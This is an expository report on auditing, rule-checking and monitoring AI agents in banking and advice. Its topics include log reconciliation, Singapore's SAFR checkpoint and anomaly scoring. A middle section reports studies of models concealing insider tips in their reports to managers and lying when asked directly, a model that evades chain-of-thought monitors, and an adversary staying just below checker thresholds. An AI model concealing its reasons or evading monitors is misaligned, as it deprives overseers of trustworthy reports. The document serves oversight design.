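The negligible term covers forged signatures and broken hashes. The other terms are the probabilities that an action never reached the log, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the clock's readings were out of order. A firm can reduce the first of these, ε(missing), by giving only one component credentials that can change anything, and by making that component wait until the log has sealed an entry before it acts. The guarantee no longer holds if those credentials leak or if somebody leaves an old service account active.

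### Matching the log against the world

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a test that would expose the unlogged payment. The test compares the changes that actually occurred with the log entries marked as approved and successfully executed. It reduces each change and entry to an operation and a target, and keeps duplicates. The log passes only if the changes and entries match one to one.

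Suppose the second of the three payments went to account 74 because some piece of software swapped two digits after approval.

S = {pay 12, pay 47, pay 85}

D = {pay 12, pay 74, pay 85}

The log fails the test in both directions, because the payment to account 74 has no entry and the entry for account 47 has no payment. The hash chain would not have detected the mistake, since nobody altered the log. The hidden $600 would also fail the test, as an extra item in D. The test catches unlogged actions, wrong targets, entries for things that never happened, and approved actions that failed silently but were logged as successful.

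This check is similar to an accountant reconciling the books with the bank statement, and the two sides have to come from different sources. If D is built from the confirmations that the agent's own payment tool returned, a fault in that tool can corrupt both sides in the same way.

Metere acknowledges several limits of the test. If the agent sends $2,500 to account 47 when it had approval for $250, the operation and the target still match, so the log passes. A bank can catch this by also comparing amounts. An entry that was wrong from the start is harder to catch. If the agent misread an invoice, asked to pay account 74, received approval and paid it, the log matches what happened even though the money went to a stranger. The bank can find that error only by going back to the invoice or the client's instruction. The test also misses actions that change nothing, such as when the triage agent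 looked at the payee's account against the bank's rules. Only an access log kept by the account system itself would show that.

Metere ran the test 27,000 times on simulated agents working on files, with and without faults that he had planted, and it made no mistakes. The faults were of the four kinds that the test catches by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the test correctly. Metere works for the company that makes the software.

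### Speed, and whether blocking matters more

Published measurements suggest that recording an agent's actions adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that intercepts each call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. Both teams measured their own tools, Rhodes and Kang on a single machine, and neither has shown a complete audit of an agent in commercial use. I still expect the delay to be small in practice, because hashing and signing a few kilobytes takes little computation.

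Storage is also manageable. Rhodes and Kang put the log of a standard eight-event task at about 1.1 kilobytes after compression. Including copies of everything the agent read can make the log 10 to 100 times larger. At the upper end, 110 kilobytes per task, a bank running 10,000 tasks a day would accumulate about 2.4 terabytes in six years.

A more serious objection is that firms should focus on blocking bad actions before they happen, since an audit doesn't bring the money back. This is largely right for an instant payment to a fraudster. Nian and colleagues reply that allowed actions still need a trace, that human overrides still need an explanation, and that the software that blocks an action is best placed to record it. The last point seems strongest to me, because it means a firm rarely has to choose between blocking and recording. Blocking also works only against actions that somebody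 foresaw well enough to write a rule against. Nobody had written a rule about three funds that each held the same chipmaker, and the firm would learn from the record that it needed one.

### Record-keeping duties and privacy

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers to keep ledgers and similar accounts for six years, and order records and business communications for three. All of these must be easily accessible for the first two years. FINRA's Rule 4511 requires firms to keep records for six years when the FINRA rule that requires them sets no other period. Since 2023, firms have been able to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system with a time-stamped trail from which they can re-create the original of any changed record. Rhodes and Kang present their scheme as support for these duties. The rules predate agents.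 They cover an order that an agent places and a message it sends to a client, but they do not mention the tool calls in between, which are often what a reviewer most needs. In the triage agent's case, US banks must also keep each suspicious-activity report and its supporting documents for five years.

EU rules on algorithmic trading require records closer to the fields in the table above. Firms that trade at high frequency must record the details of every order immediately after sending it and keep those records for five years. Any investment firm that uses trading algorithms must record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. An advice agent that buys a fund once a month is not trading at high frequency, but its orders might count as algorithmic trading if it sets their timing or size with little human involvement.

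The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, but that entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Investment advice is not on the list. It is therefore unclear whether the Act would require logs to be kept for either of the two agents followed here, even in 2028.

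A record that can reconstruct decisions contains copies of customers' files, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict without claiming to resolve it, and mention redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments as possible ways forward. For instance, a firm could store a client's documents separately and put only their hashes in the chain, then delete the documents on schedule and leave the chain intact. It would have to add a random number to each document before hashing it, or someone could guess short items such as account numbers and test the guesses. After the deletion, a reviewer could still verify that a document existed, but could not check any rule that depended on its contents. I don't see a way around this except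 to decide which rules the firm will still need to check in five years and keep the fields they require.

### The agent's explanation is a separate kind of evidence

Besides the logs kept by the software around it, the agent produces its own account of its actions: the reasoning it writes before it acts, the reason it enters when it closes a case, and its answers to later questions. A firm should store these, but only as evidence of what the agent reported. If the triage agent writes that it compared the payments with the roofer's invoice, the log can show whether it opened the invoice, but not whether the comparison influenced its decision.

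In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published the best-known demonstration that an agent's account can differ from its actions. They had GPT-4, which is now several generations old, play an AI investment manager at a fictional firm. The model was under pressure to perform when a colleague gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It then had to report its trades to its manager. Nobody instructed it to lie, but it could buy the shares because of the tip and then leave the tip out of its report. The researchers also varied the instructions, from wording that was permissive or stressed profit to wording that strongly discouraged such a trade, and this substantially changed how often the model made it.

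Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that people have read too much into this experiment. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure, so the result does not establish that GPT-4 had its own aim to deceive. The model also chose its words partly at random, as language models normally do, and this can produce a false statement even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. These are good objections to claims about the model's intentions, but they matter much less to Amy, because the report she received is misleading whatever the model intended.

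More recent work has reused the setting with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a transcript from *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, planned in its private reasoning to omit the tip, then reported that it had relied on public market data. When the manager asked directly, the model repeated the claim.

Shkolnikov's own tests used two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model a history in which Alpha had already traded on the tip, asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, and measured how strongly the model favoured a false "no". When the prompt said that Amy did not know about the tip, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when it said she did. The size of this difference depended heavily on the wording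 of the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Concealment was a further 48 and 24 points higher when the models were explicitly told to present the trade as the result of public analysis than when they were given only a motive.

These tests start after the trade, so they do not measure how often the models would make it. All three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. For both reasons, the tests are a poor basis for estimating how often a bank's agent would mislead its supervisor. They do suggest that an agent's answer to "did you follow the rules?" can depend on how the supervisor phrases the question and on what the agent has read about how much the supervisor already knows.

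A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why explanations given afterwards are weak evidence even when nothing is at stake. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen different options in different runs. Yet when he asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the model's context, it assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%. An agent asked why it closed an alert last month is in a similar position. It reads the case notes and the question, then generates a reason that fits them. The reason may be correct, but the agent has no memory of its earlier decision beyond what the record contains.

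### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the action

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, looks more promising because the model could not have written it to fit an outcome that had not yet happened. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

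They describe three ways in which such reasoning can mislead. The model may in effect settle on its answer when it reads the prompt, then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a human reader cannot see. Each problem needs a different test. Researchers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also alter or cut the reasoning and see whether performance drops, or paraphrase it and see whether the exact wording mattered. No single test detects all three problems, and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set.

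When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

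OpenAI notes that the findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Even a risk confined to such tasks could matter to a bank, because closing a routine alert may well be one of them. Davies and Bearman also note that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could.

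Other developers report mixed results. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. A bank may never see the raw reasoning anyway, because developers have commercial and safety reasons to withhold it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, but it is unclear whether an ordinary customer would qualify.

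A bank can still test an explanation by changing the facts behind it. Suppose the triage agent closes the 79-year-old's alert and writes that the payments fit her usual pattern. The bank can rerun the case in a test copy of the system with the score changed from 18 to 12 and then to 19, both of which keep the alert within the agent's authority. Next, it can replace her payment history with one in which she has never sent more than $100. It should run each version several times, because the agent's output varies between runs. If the decision changes with the score but not with the history, the agent did not base it on the reason it gave.

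## Checking each action against the rules

A bank can check whether the mandate permitted an action without knowing why the agent took it. A rule check compares a rule written in advance with the facts the rule refers to, either before the action takes effect or afterwards from the record. It can cover a single action, a history of actions or a duty with a deadline.

A check on a single action might test whether a payee is on the client's list. The software needs only the proposed payment and the list to do this. Several rules usually apply at once, and the action must pass them all. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a bank's customer-service agent has only the authority common to three sources: what the customer authorised, what the bank lets its representative do, and what the task requires. An agent working for one customer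 therefore has no authority over anybody else's account.

Checking a rule that covers a series of actions also requires a record of the earlier ones. If a client limits transfers to $5,000 a day and the agent has already sent $4,200, another $700 is within the limit but $900 would exceed it. Similarly, US anti-money-laundering law requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and to add up the deposits they know one person made in a day. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000.

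A duty requires the agent to do something by a deadline, such as reviewing each client's portfolio by Friday evening. The software then checks the week's record for a review of each portfolio.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's whole run as compliant if, at every step, the action is in the permitted set, the agent is working in a permitted domain, and every safety property and regulatory rule holds. Each condition concerns the current step, so the definition covers a daily limit only if the description of that step includes the running total. A missed review is not a step, so to cover it the description would also need a clock and the date of the last review.

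Even the right rule gives a wrong answer when its data are wrong. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A reviewer could not have found the missed matches from a log showing that the agent had screened every customer.

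### Why a neglected duty comes to light late

A monitor placed between the agent and the payment system can stop a forbidden payment after the agent requests it and before any money moves. It cannot stop a neglected duty this way, because there is no request to block. For example, if the agent must review a portfolio by Friday evening each week, an unreviewed portfolio does not yet break the rule on Wednesday, since the agent can still review it on Thursday. Once Friday evening has passed, the agent has broken the rule for that week and cannot correct this later.

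Until then, the correct verdict is "pending". If the rule requires a review but sets no deadline, the verdict can stay pending for ever, because the review could still happen. A vague duty such as "keep the portfolio under review" therefore needs a deadline before software can check it.

A check can sometimes show that an agent will miss a deadline before the deadline passes. If a review takes four hours and only three remain, the agent can no longer finish on time. A firm can also send a reminder or give the work to a person before the deadline, but it would then be acting on a forecast, since the agent has not yet broken the rule.

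To enforce a prohibition, the monitor must control the only route through which the agent can act. An agent can breach a duty by doing nothing, which gives the monitor no action to check, so the monitor needs a list of required actions and a clock to detect when one is overdue.

### Singapore's runtime checkpoint

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a design for a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, released it on 3 July 2026 with a group of banks and technology companies. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, as opposed to tests before its release or audits afterwards.

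Before each action, SAFR requires a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), four components then handle the envelope: agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log.

Suppose a client's advice agent may pay only five listed payees, needs her approval for any payment over $1,000, and may send at most $5,000 a day. The agent proposes to move $950 to her investment platform, which is on the list. The identity component first checks the agent against the entries in the firm's register and stops the process if an unknown program is using the agent's name.

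The controls repository, the firm's rulebook, supplies the rules that apply to this payment. These may come from the client's mandate, the firm's policies, the terms of the product and the law. The disposition engine checks the payment against them and selects one of four outcomes. Here the payee is on the list, the amount is below $1,000 and the agent has made no other payments today, so the engine executes the payment automatically. It would deny a payment to an unlisted payee and escalate one of $1,200 to the client. The fourth outcome, observe, lets an action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, which might suit the first payment to a payee she added yesterday.

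The audit log then stores the decision in a form that reveals tampering. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) quotes the white paper's list of what the log must contain: the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the basis for it, and the time taken at each stage. It also lists five factors for setting the outcome: how reversible the action is, how much money is at stake, how badly the action could affect the customer, how sensitive regulators are to it, and how unusual it is.

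The envelope is a weak point because the agent may have written it. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges an attacker could manipulate an agent into giving a false but consistent account of its work. If the envelope describes a payment of $950 and the agent's actual call is for $9,500, the engine has to check the call. This argument is sound, though Boksic's company gains from it because it sells software that captures agents' calls to other systems.

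Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. With native integration, the agent produces an envelope before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's outgoing calls. The gateway receives the real amount and payee, but it may have less information about the agent's reasons.

SAFR is not binding. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and it does not anticipate future guidance. Firms can adapt the design to their own systems. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that by October MAS had released an open-source version for them to experiment with. Hsu and colleagues regard SAFR and their own Profile as two halves of one mechanism, because runtime software can enforce the limits set out in a Profile.

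### What the trials have shown so far

Firms have tried SAFR in three areas. In payments and treasury work, agents carried out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they reviewed documents and wrote structured assessments to support compliance checks. In client engagement, they prepared insights and draft materials for staff. Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife contributed examples.

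The MAS announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), credits these uses with greater efficiency and consistency but gives no figures, including how many forbidden actions the checkpoint stopped or how many good ones it stopped. The trials are evidence that firms can fit the design to quite different kinds of work, but they don't yet show how often it makes the right decision.

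In November, the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, drew lessons from this first phase. The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that he said agents need enough autonomy to be useful, within clear boundaries, and stronger controls the more discretion and impact they have. He also warned consumers not to give agents their bank logins. When a customer's own agent sends a bank an instruction, the bank cannot tell whether the customer authorised it or whether the agent is following her instructions.

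This is a gap in SAFR's identity check, which works best for agents that the firm itself has registered. MAS plans to fill it with a "know your agent" protocol, under which a customer's agent would disclose to the bank whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and where it comes from.

### Ten payments below the limit

Suppose the same advice agent proposes ten payments of $950 in one day, all to the investment platform. Each is below the $1,000 at which the client wants to be asked. If the engine checks each payment separately, all ten pass and $9,500 leaves her account. If it also keeps a running total, it allows the first five payments, which add up to $4,750, and denies the sixth because $5,700 would exceed the daily limit. The engine can enforce that limit only if the rulebook includes it and the engine keeps track of what the agent has already sent.

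In *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft technical standard, Fernandez (2026) tested two checkers on 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable when judged alone. The checker without memory approved all 500. The other used the same scoring method but also took account of earlier requests. It let only the first two run on the agent's own authority, began to escalate at the third, and began to deny at the eleventh. The median decision took less than a microsecond, so memory need not slow the agent down much, although slow storage for the history reduces the number of requests the system can handle.

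Logic alone shows that a checker needs memory to count, and the test mainly quantifies this. The numbers depend on the thresholds Fernandez chose, and the test does not show that the other 498 transfers should have been stopped. A company that pays 500 employees from one account might produce a similar pattern every payday.

The firm also has to decide which actions to count together. An earlier version of Fernandez's system kept one count for everything an agent did, so frequent harmless operations in one area raised the agent's risk score in another. The system then refused valuable requests that a checker without memory would have approved. The next version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource.

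Counting separately for each agent creates the opposite problem. When Fernandez ran several agents on one shared resource, each got its own two approved actions, so the number of approvals grew in proportion to the number of agents. If the client with the $5,000 limit used three agents, this way of counting would let them send up to $15,000 a day together without any of them exceeding its own limit. The system therefore has to keep one total for her account and count payments from every agent toward it.

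Even a correct total can fail to stop overspending if payments are checked at the same time. If the agent submits the ten payments at once and the engine starts checking all of them before any has gone through, each check finds that the agent has sent nothing today, so all ten pass. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a sequence that avoids this. The system reserves the amount and confirms the reservation before it gives final authorisation. It then executes the payment and compares the result with the reservation. In the client's case, five payments could reserve $4,750, leaving $250, which is too little for the sixth. If one of the five later failed, the comparison would show that its $950 was free again.

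An agent or attacker that knows the limits can also stay just below them. Fernandez simulated an adversary with full knowledge of the scoring formula, and the system denied none of its requests. An absence of denials may therefore mean either that the agent behaves well or that it has learned where the thresholds are. Fernandez proposes watching for a drop in the rate at which requests reach the boundary, and sending the checker test requests that it should refuse, to confirm that it still does. Judging whether the permitted payments form a suspicious pattern is a task for anomaly detection.

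### Knight Capital's missing limit

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an error in its automated order router. The software didn't use a language model. The SEC's October 2013 order documents every step of the failure.

Knight's router took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, which reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the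 work.

When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of smaller ones, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the fault then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

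A check on single orders was unlikely to stop this, because a small order for a listed share is ordinary. Knight had no history check to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have found the error as soon as the router bought more shares than a customer had ordered.

An aggregate limit would have stopped the trading almost as quickly. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second.

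Knight's systems also sent staff 97 warning emails between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A duty to respond by a deadline would have helped. For example, the router could have stayed offline unless a named person dealt with each error message within 15 minutes. The SAFR white paper, in passages that Boksic quotes, makes a similar complaint that escalation today is often no more than an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no audit record.

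Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. It was the SEC's first under a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access.

### Two automated advisers and their promises

Wealthfront and Betterment are automated advisers that manage portfolios for retail clients. Both offered tax-loss harvesting, in which the software sells an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. It usually buys something similar to keep her invested. The US wash-sale rule disallows the loss if she buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale.

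Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. In December 2018, the SEC found that Wealthfront had failed to do so for more than three years. During that time, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service. Wealthfront paid $250,000 to settle these findings and others about its marketing.

The missing check is a simple search of the trading history, but it can't be completed at the time of the sale because half of the period it covers comes after it. Suppose the software is about to sell a fund at a $2,000 loss on 1 March. It must first look for purchases of that fund in the previous 30 days. It must then check every purchase through 31 March against the sale, including those it makes to rebalance the portfolio. If the client asks to buy the fund on 20 March, the software should probably warn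 her about the tax and let her decide.

The firm could have found the omission before any wash sale took place by listing each promise it made to clients and the check that enforced it. The promise to monitor every account would have had no matching check. An advice agent makes this exercise harder because it can make new promises in conversation. If it tells a client that it will watch her account for a fall of more than 10%, it creates a duty that won't be in any rulebook unless the firm also records the agent's promises.

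Betterment's failures were harder to see. According to the SEC's order of April 2023, the firm changed how often its software scanned accounts for losses without telling clients. It also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some of them, and two coding errors prevented the software from harvesting losses for others. Between 2016 and 2019, these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment agreed to pay $9 million to settle these and other charges.

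The average loss was at most about $160 per account, and clients had little chance of noticing it because it was a tax saving they never received. A daily check that every account had a completed scan would have exposed the change in frequency, provided that Betterment based the deadline on what it told clients and not on the software's timetable. That check would have missed the coding errors, because a faulty scan can still finish on time. To find those, Betterment needed a separate program to calculate which losses were available and compare them with what the software had harvested. It could also have set up test accounts with known losses.

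A checkpoint like SAFR's could have stopped Wealthfront's wash sales if it had contained the rule against them, because every wash sale includes a purchase that the software has to propose. It would not have caught Betterment's missing harvests, because no program proposed an action for it to check. A firm with such a checkpoint still needs a separate timetable of the actions its software is required to take.

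### Standards that code cannot test

All the rules so far refer to things software can look up, such as a payee, an amount or a date. Mandates also contain terms like "reasonable" and "in the client's interest". A firm can replace these with approximations. It might forbid its advice agent to recommend funds with annual charges above 0.5%, or to put money into shares if the client will need it within three years.

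Such rules can allow unsuitable investments and block harmless ones. The client who worked for an oil company received an energy fund that broke no condition she had set. The three-year rule would stop a client with $500,000 in insured deposits from putting $1,000 into a share fund, even though that investment could hardly harm her.

Another option is to have a second language model judge whether the proposed recommendation meets the standard, based on the client's file. SAFR leaves room for this because some of its controls, such as those on the quality of the agent's evidence, often give a probability rather than the definite answer a spending limit gives.

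The evidence on how well models check actions against rules is encouraging but indirect. Tuan and Sanyal cite a study in which a strong model agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, but they were judging the general quality of open-ended answers, not whether an action broke a rule. They also cite AgentAuditor, a 2025 system that matched human accuracy in judging agents' behaviour for safety risks on a benchmark of 2,293 records. This is closer to the task, but the benchmark covers 15 types of risk rather than a particular firm's duties to its clients.

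Neither result shows what share of breaches the model misses or what share of permitted actions it wrongly stops, and a firm needs both error rates. Overall agreement can hide them. If one recommendation in a hundred breaks the standard, a model that approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses every breach. The firm would have to measure both rates on its own cases, after experienced staff had judged those cases independently.

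Some of the errors are systematic. The study that found 80% agreement also found that models favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. This last bias is one reason not to use the same model as both agent and checker. Another is that the same attack could mislead both. If the payment reference "checked, please close" misleads the triage agent, it may well mislead an identical model that reads the same file.

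A firm can avoid some of this by using a language model to help write rules and ordinary code to apply them. *Context Is Not Authority* describes one such process, which starts with a conversation about what the policy should achieve and ends with a precise rule that software always applies in the same way. Before the rule takes effect, the firm validates it, tests it on prepared examples and runs it in shadow mode, where the software records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing.

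The prepared examples should include cases close to each threshold. For a $10,000 limit, Tuan and Sanyal's method would generate amounts just above and just below it, along with one case that complies with the rule and one that breaks it. People can read the rule and argue about it, which is much harder with a model's judgement. But the rule covers only what someone has stated precisely, so a firm may want the model to review recommendations that pass every rule and escalate the doubtful ones.

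### What false blocks cost

A checker that blocks too many actions also does harm, for example when it blocks a sale and leaves a client invested in a falling market. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything.

Suppose an advice firm's agents make 10,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 are against the client's interest. A second model checks them, catching 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It flags 45 bad recommendations and about 498 good ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is justified. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the firm needs about 90 hours of review time every day.

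For a single payment, a firm can compare the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the payment is wrong, L the loss from letting a wrong one through and c the cost of stopping a good one, then stopping it is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

With a loss (L) of $950 and a cost of $50 in late fees and staff time, the firm should stop the payment if p is above 5%. If the bank can easily reverse the action, L is small, and letting the action through and observing it may be better. This comparison does not apply where the law leaves no discretion. A bank cannot pay someone on a sanctions list, even if delaying the payment would be expensive.

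In shadow mode, the firm can estimate these harms before they affect any client. In the payroll example, a month's trial would include at least one payday, and the firm would see the checker mark nearly all the wage payments for refusal without actually blocking them.

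## Detecting unusual behaviour

Rule checks find only the problems that somebody has written a rule against. To find others, a firm can look for anomalies, which are behaviours that are improbable given a baseline of past or expected behaviour. A breach, which is behaviour that violates the mandate, need not be improbable.

Suppose a client who invests $500 a month sells her house and asks her advice agent to put the $300,000 from the sale into insured deposits until she buys another. She approves the order on screen. The order is a clear anomaly because the agent has never moved more than $500 at a time for her, but it does what she wants.

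Another client withdraws her agent's authority on 3 March, but a software fault stops the message from reaching the agent. On 5 March the agent buys the same fund for the same $500 as in each of the previous eleven months. A check against her current mandate would catch this breach, but the purchase would look ordinary in a comparison with her past ones. An anomaly gives a reviewer a reason to look at a session (one run of the agent on one task), but the reviewer still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

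### Signals and baselines

A good record already contains most of the signals that a firm can use.

| Signal | What might stand out |
|---|---|
| Order of tool calls | The triage agent drafts its narrative before it has read the payment history |
| Data accessed | It opens the file of a customer with no link to the alert |
| Amounts | The advice agent makes five payments of $950 in a day for a client who usually makes one a month |
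| Payees | Several clients' agents start paying the same new account |
| Timing | Orders go out at 3 a.m., or two seconds after the approval screen opens |
| Closing and escalation | The triage agent closes 95% of a week's alerts when it usually closes 80% |
| Running costs | One session uses ten times the usual number of model calls, perhaps because the agent is stuck in a loop |

Whether behaviour looks unusual depends on the baseline it is compared with. The agent's own past is the most specific baseline, but a new agent has none. Other agents that do the same work provide a baseline from the first day if their cases are similar. For example, an agent that handles business accounts will have good reasons to open more files than one that handles students' accounts. A third baseline is a written description of the steps the work should involve. It takes effort to produce and goes out of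 date, but it doesn't come from observed behaviour, so a fault already present in the agent's work cannot have shaped it.

### Scoring a session by its surprisal

One simple method treats a session as a chain of steps and measures how often each step has followed the one before it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates these transition probabilities by counting from agents' logs. Suppose a bank's triage agent has read a payment history 10,000 times. If it then drafted a narrative 9,000 times and opened an unrelated customer's file 10 times, the estimated probabilities of those next steps are 0.9 and 0.001.

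The surprisal of a step with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the step is half as likely. The usual step scores 0.15 bits and the look-up of an unrelated customer about 10. The score for a session is the sum over its steps:

score = Σ −log₂ p(this step, given the previous step)

A session of five usual steps scores 5 × 0.15, or about 0.8 bits. If one of the five is the look-up, the score is 4 × 0.15 + 9.97, or about 10.6 bits. Adding surprisals is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the bank would expect about one session in 1,500 to follow that exact path. With a threshold of, say, 8 bits, the software would send the session to a reviewer.

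A step the agent has never taken before would have a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprisal. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also applies, is to add one to every count. If 20 different steps could follow a payment history and the bank has 10,000 observations, an unseen step gets a probability of 1/10,020, or 13.3 bits. Its surprisal is lower when there are fewer observations. With only 50, the same step would get 1/70, or 6.1 bits, and would fall below the threshold.

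Long sessions can also score high without containing anything unusual. Seventy usual steps add up to 10.6 bits, as much as the short session with the look-up. Dividing by the number of steps removes this effect but makes a single unusual step harder to detect. A 70-step session with one look-up averages 0.29 bits per step, against 0.15 for one without. *TRACER* (2026), which scores agents' dialogues by the surprisal of their words, has a similar problem because routine words outweigh the informative ones. A bank can compare each session only with others of similar length, or score it by its single most surprising step. *An Efficient Anomaly Detection Framework for Wireless Sensor Networks Using Markov Process* (2025) similarly flags any single transition whose probability falls below a threshold.

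The method's ability to detect unusual behaviour depends mostly on how the bank defines a step. If the software records every look-up as "open file", the forbidden one has the same probability as the routine ones. The software has to check whether the customer number in the call matches the one in the alert, and label matching and non-matching look-ups differently. The method also uses only the previous step to estimate the probability of the next, so if one payment often follows another, ten payments in a row may never look odd. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests whether a model that uses the previous two steps fits the logs better. It treats constant probabilities over time as an assumption that needs checking.

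### Learned sequence models

A neural network can use more of the session than just the previous step. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network on 5,752 good trajectories, which are the full sequences of an agent's steps. The network compresses each trajectory into a short list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the trajectory from that list. It learns to rebuild normal trajectories well, so a large error suggests a badly formed one. It also learns to represent each task with numbers close to those for suitable plans, which helps it detect a sensible plan for the wrong task.

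Advani made test anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. The network caught 91% of them, and 94% of its alarms were correct, which implies it flagged about 5% of the good trajectories. It also caught 86% of the anomalies in a security benchmark and 92% in a set of failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so false-alarm rates can't be calculated for them. The network took 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while the language models Advani tested as judges took more than half a second. It did worse on trajectories of more than ten steps, and a thorough fraud investigation could easily be that long.

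In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM built a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and ran it on 525 prompts with different models and instructions. Experts wrote down the expected path for each prompt. The researchers called a run anomalous if it left that path, used any agent or tool more than once, or produced an error. Their best detector, trained on labelled normal and anomalous runs, found 97.0% of the anomalies, and 99.8% of the runs it flagged were anomalous. A detector trained only on normal runs did almost as well.

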